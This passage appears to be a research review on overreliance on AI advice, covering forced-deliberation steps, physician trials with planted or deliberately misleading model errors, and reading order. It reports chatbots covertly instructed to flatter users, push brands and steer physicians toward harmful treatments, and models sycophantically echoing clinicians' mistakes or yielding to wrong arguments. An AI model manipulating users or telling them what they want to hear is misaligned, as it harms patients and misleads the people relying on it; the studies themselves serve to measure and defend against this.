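Five studies with 731 participants by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer the most useful explanation of why one step sharpens judgement while another only makes people refuse advice. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. On this account, people who accept wrong advice may have decided that checking isn't worth the trouble, rather than being thoughtless.

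A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose a right answer is worth V to the user, doing the task alone costs d in effort and always succeeds, and the AI is right with probability p. Accepting its answer unchecked is worth pV on average. Checking costs c and reveals any mistake, after which the user does the task herself. Checking is the better choice if

c < (1 − p) × (V − d)

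If V is 10, d is 4 and the AI is right 80% of the time, she should check only if it costs her less than 1.2. If a warning persuades her that the AI is right only 60% of the time, the limit rises to 2.4. An explanation that makes a mistake easy to see lowers c. A compulsory delay adds the same cost whether or not she checks, so it changes nothing unless she uses the time to think. Committing first can make checking almost free, because she has already done the work and only has to compare two answers. (That holds only if she made a real attempt and didn't type a guess to get past the screen.)

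Several results fit this account. When Bo and colleagues left out the AI's final estimate for the jars, participants had to do arithmetic to find out what the AI was advising, and many ignored the advice, whether it was good or bad. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations, in which the AI showed part of a solution and left people to complete it, to encourage them to think it through. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, summarizing the study, report that people relied on wrong answers less with a partial solution than with no explanation, but that a complete solution reduced this reliance further. A complete solution is presumably easier to check than one with gaps. The summary covers only reliance on wrong answers, so we can't tell from it whether people also rejected correct ones.

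The meal experiment doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. If checking the AI's answer takes almost no effort once people have committed to their own, committing first should have worked better than the 30-second wait, but it wasn't detectably better. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form their own guess while they wait. If so, people in both designs end up comparing their own answer with the AI's.

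Professional work often has no single right answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied writing tasks, such as a report based on a long set of product reviews, in which the AI wrote a plan and then a draft. Before judging the draft, 214 participants answered short questions about the plan. One group had to identify what the plan took for granted, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third answered both sets of questions. A control group answered none.

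The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Asking both sets of questions brought no clear advantage and may have done harm. Participants nonetheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a forced step by its popularity. If people check more when checking takes less effort, the assumption questions may have helped because they direct the reader to places where the plan can fail, while a hypothetical change requires imagining a whole new draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues mainly report on overreliance, but a user who questions every assumption could also send back drafts that were good enough.

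Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing interventions in a psychiatric setting, where 373 participants judged the risk of violence with the help of biased AI recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that none of the three reduced the bias in people's decisions, and that the failure was most evident among participants with a low need for cognition. This agrees with the pattern Buçinca and colleagues found for complete answers. Another possible reason for the failure is that nobody can verify a prediction of violence when it is made. Participants who stop to think can check the recommendation only against their own impressions, which may share its bias. The experiment doesn't show whether the interventions made participants reject sound recommendations.

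Changing the advice itself worked in a similar setting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged information without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, and people who aren't swayed by a biased flag may not be swayed by a correct one either. Still, unlike a compulsory pause, rewording the advice takes none of the user's time.

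### Forced replies in a longer conversation

A chatbot conversation can run to dozens of messages, and a step that people tolerate once may annoy them by the tenth time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this with software that monitors a conversation and shows a cartoon dog that barks when the chatbot is manipulative. In their experiment, 150 people used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. On 10 of its 28 turns, the chatbot followed a hidden instruction to flatter the user, favour a brand, claim human experiences, introduce a topic the user had not raised or encourage something harmful.

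One group had no help. Two were briefed beforehand, and one of these also did a writing exercise. The other two received a warning whenever the software detected manipulation. One could dismiss the warning, and the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Condition | AI-steered choices that participants followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
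| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning with compulsory reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss differed significantly from no help. It had a large effect on one decision, in which the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half the participants without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the compulsory reply would work best.

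With only 30 people in each group, the 9-point gap between the two warnings could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that compulsory replies do harm, but it gives no sign that they help. Fatigue may explain the gap. The reported detection rates imply about 13 warnings per person in 28 turns, including roughly four on turns with no planned manipulation. The software accepted a reply of any length, so participants could type a word and carry on. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people assign to language models, mentions evidence that forcing can worsen automation bias in some settings, and links this to the fatigue physicians develop when software alerts them too often.

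People could resist the manipulation without recognising it. Every message had a button for reporting manipulation, but 80% of participants never used it on a manipulative turn, and those who got the dismissable warning used it about as rarely as those without help. The measure of success covers only choices that followed planned manipulation, so it can't show whether the warnings also put people off the chatbot's ordinary, useful suggestions. That is a real possibility, given the false alarms.

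### Advice that ignored the user's opinion

These experiments provide little evidence about echoed errors, because the researchers fixed the advice, or at least the manipulation, in advance. Buçinca and colleagues generated suggestions from a table of ingredients, and Puppart and Aru used screenshots. Bo and colleagues had participants write down an answer before seeing any advice, but GPT-4o had produced the advice beforehand, so it couldn't adapt to their answers. For their analysis of reliance, they also removed every case in which the first answer matched the advice, about 13% of cases on the logic questions. That makes sense for studying how people respond to disagreement, but it also removes every case in which a participant and the AI had made the same mistake.

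The chatbot in the experiment with the cartoon dog did respond to users, and flattery was one of its five tactics. But when flattering, it was instructed to compliment the user's taste and then make its own suggestion. Participants followed 77% of these suggestions, the highest rate for any tactic, and reported only 4% of the flattering turns. These figures suggest that praise makes people more receptive to the model's ideas, but they don't show what happens when the model supports a user's mistaken idea. Following a suggestion after a compliment also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the suggestion may have been good.

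There is reason to expect forced steps to work less well when an AI repeats the user's answer. Buçinca and colleagues thought that committing first would make people study the explanation, especially when the AI disagreed with them, because they would want to know why. Users have no disagreement to investigate if the AI repeats their answer. Agreement can also make checking seem less worth the effort. In the earlier example with two diagnoses, the physician was 60% sure of hers, and an AI's agreement raised that to 86% if she took it for an independent opinion. With V at 10 and d at 4, the most effort she should spend on checking, given her confidence, falls from 2.4 to less than 0.9, even though her diagnosis is no more likely to be right than before if the AI agrees automatically.

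Researchers could compare how many errors a forced step prevents when a live model has seen the user's answer and when it hasn't. They would have every participant write down an answer, pass it to the model for only half of them, and impose the forced step on half of each group.

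## Physician trials with flawed or misleading language models

Most of the people who followed wrong suggestions in the forced-step experiments were lay people with little knowledge to check the suggestions against. Physicians know more and are responsible for the result, so they might resist bad advice better. Since 2025, several trials have tested this by giving physicians written cases and a language model that was sometimes wrong, usually by the researchers' design.

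### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose the same six vignettes, each with a ChatGPT-4o recommendation that the physician could read or ignore. Half of the physicians got recommendations without planted errors, while the other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had put into three of the six. A registry entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

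Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Under the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered in advance as *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participating physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The scorers rated the top diagnosis separately.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
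|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

The registered plan implies that these averages cover all six cases. If so, they understate the effect of flawed advice, because both groups got sound advice on three of the cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted drop on the three flawed cases averaged about 28 points, or 37 for the top diagnosis. The drop was probably larger still among physicians who read the flawed advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

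It is harder to tell how much of this drop was automation bias, because the trial had no group without AI. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a talk abstract, describes the comparison group as unassisted, but that group had error-free advice from ChatGPT. Physicians who got a flawed recommendation therefore saw a wrong answer and also lacked the right one that the comparison group had. Some physicians would have missed these diagnoses without AI.

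The lack of correct advice could account for much of the difference. The same talk abstract attributes a 27.5-point gain in an earlier trial to AI-literacy training. That trial appears to be *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, whose 60 participants had all received training, so the gain probably came from access to a language model rather than from the training. If good advice raises scores by about 27 points, losing it could by itself explain a drop of 28. The two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, so this is only a possibility, but it means the harm from reading wrong advice could be anywhere from small to very large.

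The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make flawed advice harmless, and it is often cited as evidence that physicians follow wrong advice despite training. But since every participant had taken the course, it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Training may mainly help people use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* contrasts an earlier trial, in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' reasoning, with more recent work that suggests larger benefits when training accompanies the model. A course that makes physicians more willing to use a model could also make them more willing to follow its mistakes, but nobody has yet compared trained and untrained physicians on the same flawed advice.

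The small number of physicians is less of a problem than it looks, because the registered plan called for 25 per group to detect a difference of 8 points, and the trial had 22 per group and found a larger difference. The small number of cases is a greater concern. Only three recommendations contained errors, so one very persuasive error could have produced much of the result.

### A nudge with two parts

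A later trial from the same university, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is the closest test so far of a remedy for physicians who use a language model. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could again consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups got the flawed advice, but only one got a nudge, a change in how the advice appears that steers people without compelling them.

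The first part of the nudge was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second part rated the specific recommendation with a number and a traffic light. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

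Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90%. If the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 70%, the average is 85% and the light is red. If they rate it at 98%, 95% and 92%, the average is 95% and the light is orange. The rule compares the models' confidence with ChatGPT's accuracy, so it works only if the recommendations they rate highly are usually correct, and three overconfident models could give a wrong recommendation an orange light.

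Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could therefore be anywhere from negligible to as large as the whole loss that Qazi and colleagues attributed to flawed advice.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed advice, and a hospital would need to know the two effects separately. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was sound, it must have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was flawed. But half of the recommendations in this trial were flawed, far more than one would hope to see in a clinic. If one in ten were flawed, a 15-point gain on those cases would raise the overall average by only 1.5 points. Even that benefit would disappear if the nudge also lowered scores on sound advice by about 2 points, although the gain on flawed advice would then have to be about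 17 points to match the trial's average. A loss that small is plausible because an orange or red light beside a correct recommendation gives a physician a reason to doubt it.

The nudge itself takes little of the physician's time, because she does not have to click or answer anything. Re-examining a case after a red light takes longer. Participants had about 12 minutes per vignette, enough for a second look, but a physician with a full waiting room may see the same red light and do nothing about it.

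The nudge targets the user, as does the compulsory wait that researchers tested on lay people, but its traffic light also adds information from other models that casts doubt on the recommendation. As with the medical checklists, that information may explain more of the improvement than any change in how physicians think. The trial can't settle this because physicians in the nudge group saw the traffic light and the accuracy figure together. A group with only the accuracy figure would show whether a general reminder has any effect, and the mixed results with disclaimers and warnings suggest that it might not.

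The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. Other models may notice an error that a researcher inserts into an otherwise sound recommendation, but they may share the errors that ChatGPT makes by itself. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which models' errors were more similar to other models' errors than to physicians'. A panel of models is therefore likely to miss some of the mistakes that a second physician would catch.

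### Answering first and checking the sources

Another possible safeguard is to show physicians the evidence behind the advice and make them check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant that looks up passages in guidelines and a dermatology textbook and cites them with its answer. CORA's mistakes arose naturally, since the researchers planted none.

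Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first had to record an answer alone, and then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. But the check protected physicians unevenly. In 48 decisions, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

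Chanda and colleagues point out that no source can truly support a wrong answer, and suggest that physicians mistook passages on the right topic for proof. A passage about the right drug, for example, may not show that the drug suits this patient. Alternatively, some physicians may have read the passages generously because they already found CORA's answer convincing, since they rated the passages only after seeing it. Either way, a compulsory check can leave a physician more confident in a mistake if the evidence merely looks relevant, and a green traffic light beside a wrong recommendation might do the same.

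These figures come from 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. They also had no group that skipped the check, so physicians might have done worse without it.

### A model instructed to mislead

In the trials so far, physicians read a finished recommendation. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) instead tested conversations with a model that the researchers had told to mislead. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with the help of an AI.

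Each physician unknowingly used the same model in two conditions. In one, the model had instructions to steer physicians towards harmful options, and in the other towards correct ones. An expert panel had agreed in advance which options were harmful and which were correct. Barrit and colleagues analysed 2,485 decisions.

| | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
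|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% CI, 43 to 51). Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

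This trial tested more than 200 specialists in their own field, so it provides much stronger evidence than the two Lahore trials did that giving professionals the final decision isn't enough. It still measures a worst case, because ordinary models make mistakes without pursuing a harmful goal across decisions. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, it also lacked a condition without AI. It compared the misleading model with one that steered physicians towards the right answer. Physicians without AI would probably have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time, so the misleading model's own effect was probably somewhat smaller than 47 percentage points.

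This trial didn't include a forced step, so it can't show whether a timeout or a written first answer would have helped. It does cast doubt on any remedy that relies on physicians noticing a problem with the AI. Sycophancy should be even harder to notice, because physicians rarely find agreement odd.

### How far experience protects

Barrit and colleagues found that clinical experience gave no clear protection. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of an August 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues, describes an experiment with more encouraging results. Nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady, and they deferred to wrong advice less than medical students did.

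These results conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues compared people with no medical training, some training and a full career, while Barrit and colleagues compared specialists with other specialists. Medical knowledge could protect people considerably even if ten more years of practice added little. The AI advisers also differed. A physician can check a single explanation of a skin condition against what she knows, whereas a conversation over several decisions gives a misleading model more chances to persuade her.

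In the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, wrong suggestions hurt moderately experienced radiologists nearly as much as beginners, with accuracy falling from 81.3% to 24.8%. The experiment began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. A good model would give physicians a similarly reliable start, since it may go many cases without an obvious mistake.

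Physicians may not learn of a tool's mistakes from their patients' results, either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into those who would respond well to a drug and those who wouldn't. The drug worked equally well in both groups, but the physicians had difficulty learning that the classification was wrong, even though they saw each patient's result. Outside an experiment, feedback is often slower or never comes, as when a patient with a missed bleed goes to another hospital.

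### When the physician is wrong first

All these trials concern mistakes that the model brought to the case. The two Lahore trials used recommendations written in advance, so a physician's opinion couldn't change them. The model in the trial by Barrit and colleagues could respond to what physicians wrote, but the researchers had already chosen where it should lead them. A sycophantic model has no such target and goes wherever the physician is already heading. (The trial of AI as a first or second opinion by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, comes closer to this, because the model could see the clinicians' own diagnoses.)

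The study of CORA can still help to estimate what an echo would cost, because physicians recorded an answer before they saw the AI's. The published counts are enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions:

| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA right** | 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong |
| **CORA wrong** | 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong | 0 became right, 44 stayed wrong |

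When a physician and CORA were both wrong, the physician never switched to the right answer, even though all the physicians had committed to an answer first and then examined the evidence. There were 44 of these errors, compared with 17 in which a physician gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. The skin-lesion data of Wies and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Some of the 44 questions were presumably hard, and since they were multiple choice, the physician and CORA may sometimes have picked different wrong answers.

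CORA did not have access to the physicians' answers, so it contradicted them whenever it reached a different conclusion. If it had instead agreed automatically half the time, and physicians had kept their answer whenever it agreed, about 55 of the 110 corrections would have disappeared, along with 8 or 9 of the 17 harmful changes. The improvement in accuracy would have fallen from 11.8 points to about 5.5. A nudge that made physicians warier of CORA's advice might have prevented some of the harmful changes, but it could not have restored corrections that CORA no longer offered.

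Amoei and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge a model by both its accuracy and how often it errs on the same cases as their clinicians. CORA and the physicians were wrong together 44 times, compared with about 27 times if their errors had been independent. This happened even without sycophancy, and a model that automatically agreed with physicians would raise that number. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital first run the model and its clinicians separately on the same cases, then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. Only the second stage can show whether the model echoes clinicians, because it isn't given their opinions in the first.

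## Trials of who gives the first opinion

Committing first can protect a physician from the AI's mistakes, but it can also expose the AI to hers if she pastes her answer into the chat with the case. Her risk depends on what she sees before she answers, and the model's depends on what is in its prompt. Software can control the two separately:

| | Model doesn't have the clinician's view | Model has the clinician's view |
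|---|---|---|
| **Clinician sees the AI's answer first** | She may adopt its mistake | Each may copy the other, as in a long chat |
| **Clinician answers first** | Neither can copy the other | The model may echo her mistake |

No published trial with clinicians appears to have compared all four arrangements, but several have compared two.

### Image readers who commit first

Software that reads medical images normally analyses the image without using the radiologist's report, so studies of reading order in radiology show only how the order affects the clinician. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image, and eight had to record a provisional reading first. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start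 reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own reading first.

The flag, a red triangle, appeared whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so a jump in how often radiologists reported findings at that threshold must come mainly from the triangle. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately and 11 points for those who first committed to their own opinion.

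A drawback of committing first was that the radiologists then rarely changed their minds. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional readings, equivalent to about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably passed up many good corrections. The two groups took almost the same time and had almost the same overall accuracy (90% for those who committed first and 91% for those who didn't).

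Other studies disagree about whether the AI or the clinician should give the first opinion. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who thought aloud as they worked made the best diagnoses when the AI's advice came after their own opinion. They studied the case and the AI's reasons more thoroughly, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In a mammography simulation described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the order made almost no difference. Six radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases when it came first, and abandoned a correct reading for it in 61 of 180 when it came second. Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both numbers, although the radiologists used them in a later session and may have benefited from practice. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists'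 Assessment*, a review of lung-scan studies, reports that sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher when the AI came second, but reading took longer.

Wrong AI advice can still do harm when clinicians commit to their own answer first. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, all the dermatologists answered before seeing the AI's advice, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

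Another reason to let clinicians look first is that an AI's answer can change what they pay attention to. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Readers also examined those images less closely, according to gaze measurements. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the patient's history, which the AI didn't have. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable, but that relationship reversed when the AI's prediction was displayed beside it.

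### Seventy physicians and a model that could read their answers

Everett's team varied whether the physician or a language model gave the first opinion. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 still in training, worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the team had instructed to act as a diagnostic collaborator.

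In the AI-first workflow, 27 physicians pasted in the case and saw the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the AI-second workflow, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, then pasted in the case and their answers. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, and then to compare the two in a table with a critique of each diagnosis. The physicians could then keep or revise their answers.

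Graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing where it came from. The score covered the plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Condition | Whose answers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | AI-second physicians, before they saw the AI's output | 75% |
| AI second | The same physicians, afterwards | 82% |
| AI first | The other 27 physicians | 85% |
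| AI alone | The model, in 30 of its AI-first responses | 87% |

The paper also gives a median of 89.5% for AI alone, which the abstract appears to round up to 90%. The abstract compares this median with the physicians' means, which makes the AI's lead look larger than it was. When means are compared, the AI led AI-first physicians by 2 points and AI-second physicians by 5, and neither workflow differed significantly from the AI alone.

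Both workflows clearly beat conventional resources. The AI-second gain was measured with a before-and-after comparison, so part of it could be due to taking a second look at the case, although second looks did little in the earlier medical trials. The 3-point difference between the workflows could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points.

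Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did score significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points (1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. These decisions account for only four of the 19 points, so the lead is about a third of a point per case. It is also less certain than it looks, because the test treated cases as independent although each physician contributed about four cases.

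This model scored well above the unaided physicians, so anything that moved them towards its answers, including anchoring, would tend to raise their scores. The result therefore doesn't show that clinicians should generally see the AI's answer first. The trial included no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong. Even so, after physicians in the AI-second group saw the model's output, their actionable scores fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

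AI-second physicians may have gained less because they were reluctant to revise an answer they had already written, as the veterinary radiologists were. Alternatively, the model may have added less because it had already received their answers. The trial can't separate these explanations, because AI-second physicians both committed to an answer first and showed it to the model.

### How far the model copied the physicians

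During the sessions, the facilitator noticed that the model seemed to be drawing on physicians' answers in its supposedly independent analysis. Everett and colleagues then randomly sampled 29 cases from each workflow and checked how often all three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list. All three appeared in 48% of AI-second cases and 3% of AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

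Physicians in the AI-first group saw the model's list before answering and could have copied from it. Everett and colleagues therefore compared the model's lists from that group with answers that AI-second physicians wrote about the same vignettes before using the AI. The AI-first figure of 3% estimates how often the model and a physician would agree completely by coincidence.

The gap is 14 cases against 1, which is too large to put down to chance. But the 58 cases came from only two of the six vignettes, and the researchers looked for the effect after noticing signs of it. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether two diagnoses were equivalent. The count also doesn't show that copying did any harm. The model listed five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the physician's and still have room for the right one, and adding a colleague's plausible suggestion can be sensible.

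The workflows also differed in other ways. The comparison table appeared automatically for AI-second physicians and was optional for the others, and the model failed to produce it in 10% of AI-second cases. A third of AI-second physicians exchanged no further messages with the model, compared with 11% of AI-first physicians. These differences could have affected the scores, but they don't explain the overlap, because the model wrote its own analysis before any of them could affect it. Six AI-second physicians departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in only the vignette. Those who did that got a second opinion from a model that hadn't seen their assessment, which would have reduced the overlap.

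Lopez and colleagues provided the better test by rerunning the trial's cases and varying only whether GPT-4o saw a physician's original answers. They ran each vignette 20 times without the answers and 20 times with them. At least three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in 8.3% of the model's lists without the answers and in 79.4% with them. For next steps, the share rose from 12.6% to 75.2%. No physician used these outputs to make decisions, but no other study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have come closer to isolating the effect of showing a model the clinician's view.

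Those figures come from 67 sets of answers. Lopez and colleagues analysed another 25 separately because the physician had missed both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. So most of the agreement they measured was with reasonable work. In their simulations with published hospital cases, GPT-4o included the right diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often when it was given a clinician's mistaken reasoning. Expert raters considered some of the clinician's proposed next steps potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those in at least one of 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting lost no accuracy, but it still repeated 11% of those steps.

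All of these models had instructions to do their own analysis. But a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so an instruction about what to consider first can't hide the physician's answer from it. To hide the answer, the software has to leave it out of the prompt.

### Two private answers and a comparison

Breast screening already has a version of this safeguard. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and any disagreement goes to arbitration, although programmes differ in how much the readers share with each other. In *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) simulated double reading with an AI as the independent second reader. In the simulation, this arrangement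 increased the share of cancers found without increasing false alarms.

A similar procedure for a chatbot could have four steps:

1. The clinician records a leading diagnosis, an alternative and a next step in a field that the model can't read.
2. The software sends the case to the model in a new session, without that field.
3. The software saves both answers and only then shows them side by side.
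4. If they differ, the clinician names a finding or test that could settle the matter and obtains it, or asks a colleague.

Recording the next step matters because people can keep their own diagnosis but follow the AI on what to do about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents judged mammograms with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

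This procedure could catch both errors in the headache example, because each physician's recorded answer would differ from the model's and a scan would show which was right.

The dermatology data from Chanda and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many errors such a comparison would expose. The AI, which hadn't seen the physicians' answers, contradicted at least 80% of the wrong ones. If it had automatically agreed with the physicians half the time, that figure would have fallen to about 40%. The comparison would also have flagged 48 correct answers, so about 30% of all decisions would have needed the fourth step. That is a lot of extra work for a busy clinic, so it might use the procedure only when a missed diagnosis would be dangerous.

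Exposing an error doesn't always correct it. Even when the AI was right, the physicians in that study kept their own wrong answer about a third of the time, and the veterinary radiologists hardly ever changed theirs. So when the answers differ, the procedure should require new evidence or another person, not just ask the clinician to think again. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists an independent first reading and a record of every time the pathologist overrides the AI among the designs that researchers have tested. A hospital could use such records to find out whether the pathologist or the AI tends to be right.

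Arguing with the same model is a poor way to settle a disagreement. Lopez and colleagues simulated clinicians who argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis after the model had chosen the right one. GPT-4o gave way 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning gave way in only 6% to 7% of cases, but when it was wrong and the clinician was right, it accepted the correction in only about 27%. If clinicians share their view with the model, admitting doubt may help. In a separate test, GPT-5 without reasoning missed the right diagnosis more often when it was given clinicians' mistaken notes, but adding an opening statement that the clinician wasn't confident removed this effect.

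If the clinician and the model each answer without seeing the other's answer, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from a model that has seen the clinician's answer, as the odds calculation showed, but it can still make the clinician too confident. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when residents changed only their confidence after seeing an AI's output, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. These residents may not have looked at the image again.

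### What still leaks

A clinician's opinion can still reach the model through the case description when the prompt leaves out the diagnosis. Participants in the trial by Everett and colleagues pasted in a ready-made vignette. In a clinic, the physician often writes the summary, usually after he has begun to suspect something. A physician who suspects migraine might write that a 45-year-old woman with long-standing migraine has a severe headache and a normal examination. All of this could be true, but it omits that the headache began suddenly on the stairs. The model may well answer migraine, and he will have more reason than before to trust its agreement, because the software shows that his diagnosis was withheld from the model.

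Researchers don't seem to have measured how much a slanted summary changes a model's answer. To test this, they could lead half of a group of physicians to suspect migraine, have them all summarise the same patient, give the summaries to one model, and compare the answers. The nearest evidence is a small observational study by Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*. Its 12 clinicians mostly used a chatbot to look up facts or confirm what they thought, often picking out one confirming detail before moving on. They engaged more deeply when the model played a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. Writing such a note might make clinicians think harder, but it can also be an argument for their own diagnosis.

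The physician's question can also reveal his diagnosis. "Which migraine drug should she have?" shows that he thinks the patient has migraine, even if the summary is neutral. An earlier conversation can contain his opinion too, just as the patient's record can, so Everett and colleagues told participants to open a new chat for each case, but not all of them did.

A fixed form could close some of these gaps. If it included a question about whether the headache began suddenly, the physician would have to record that decisive fact before anyone proposed a diagnosis, and both he and the model would have it. It would also be harder for him to slant the patient's account if it were recorded in her own words before he saw her. But neither the form nor her account could supply the result of an examination he skipped because he was already sure of migraine. A blind model would need a way to request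 missing findings before it answered, and the physician would have to go back to the patient to get them.

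## Experiments with agreeable advisers, warnings and user training

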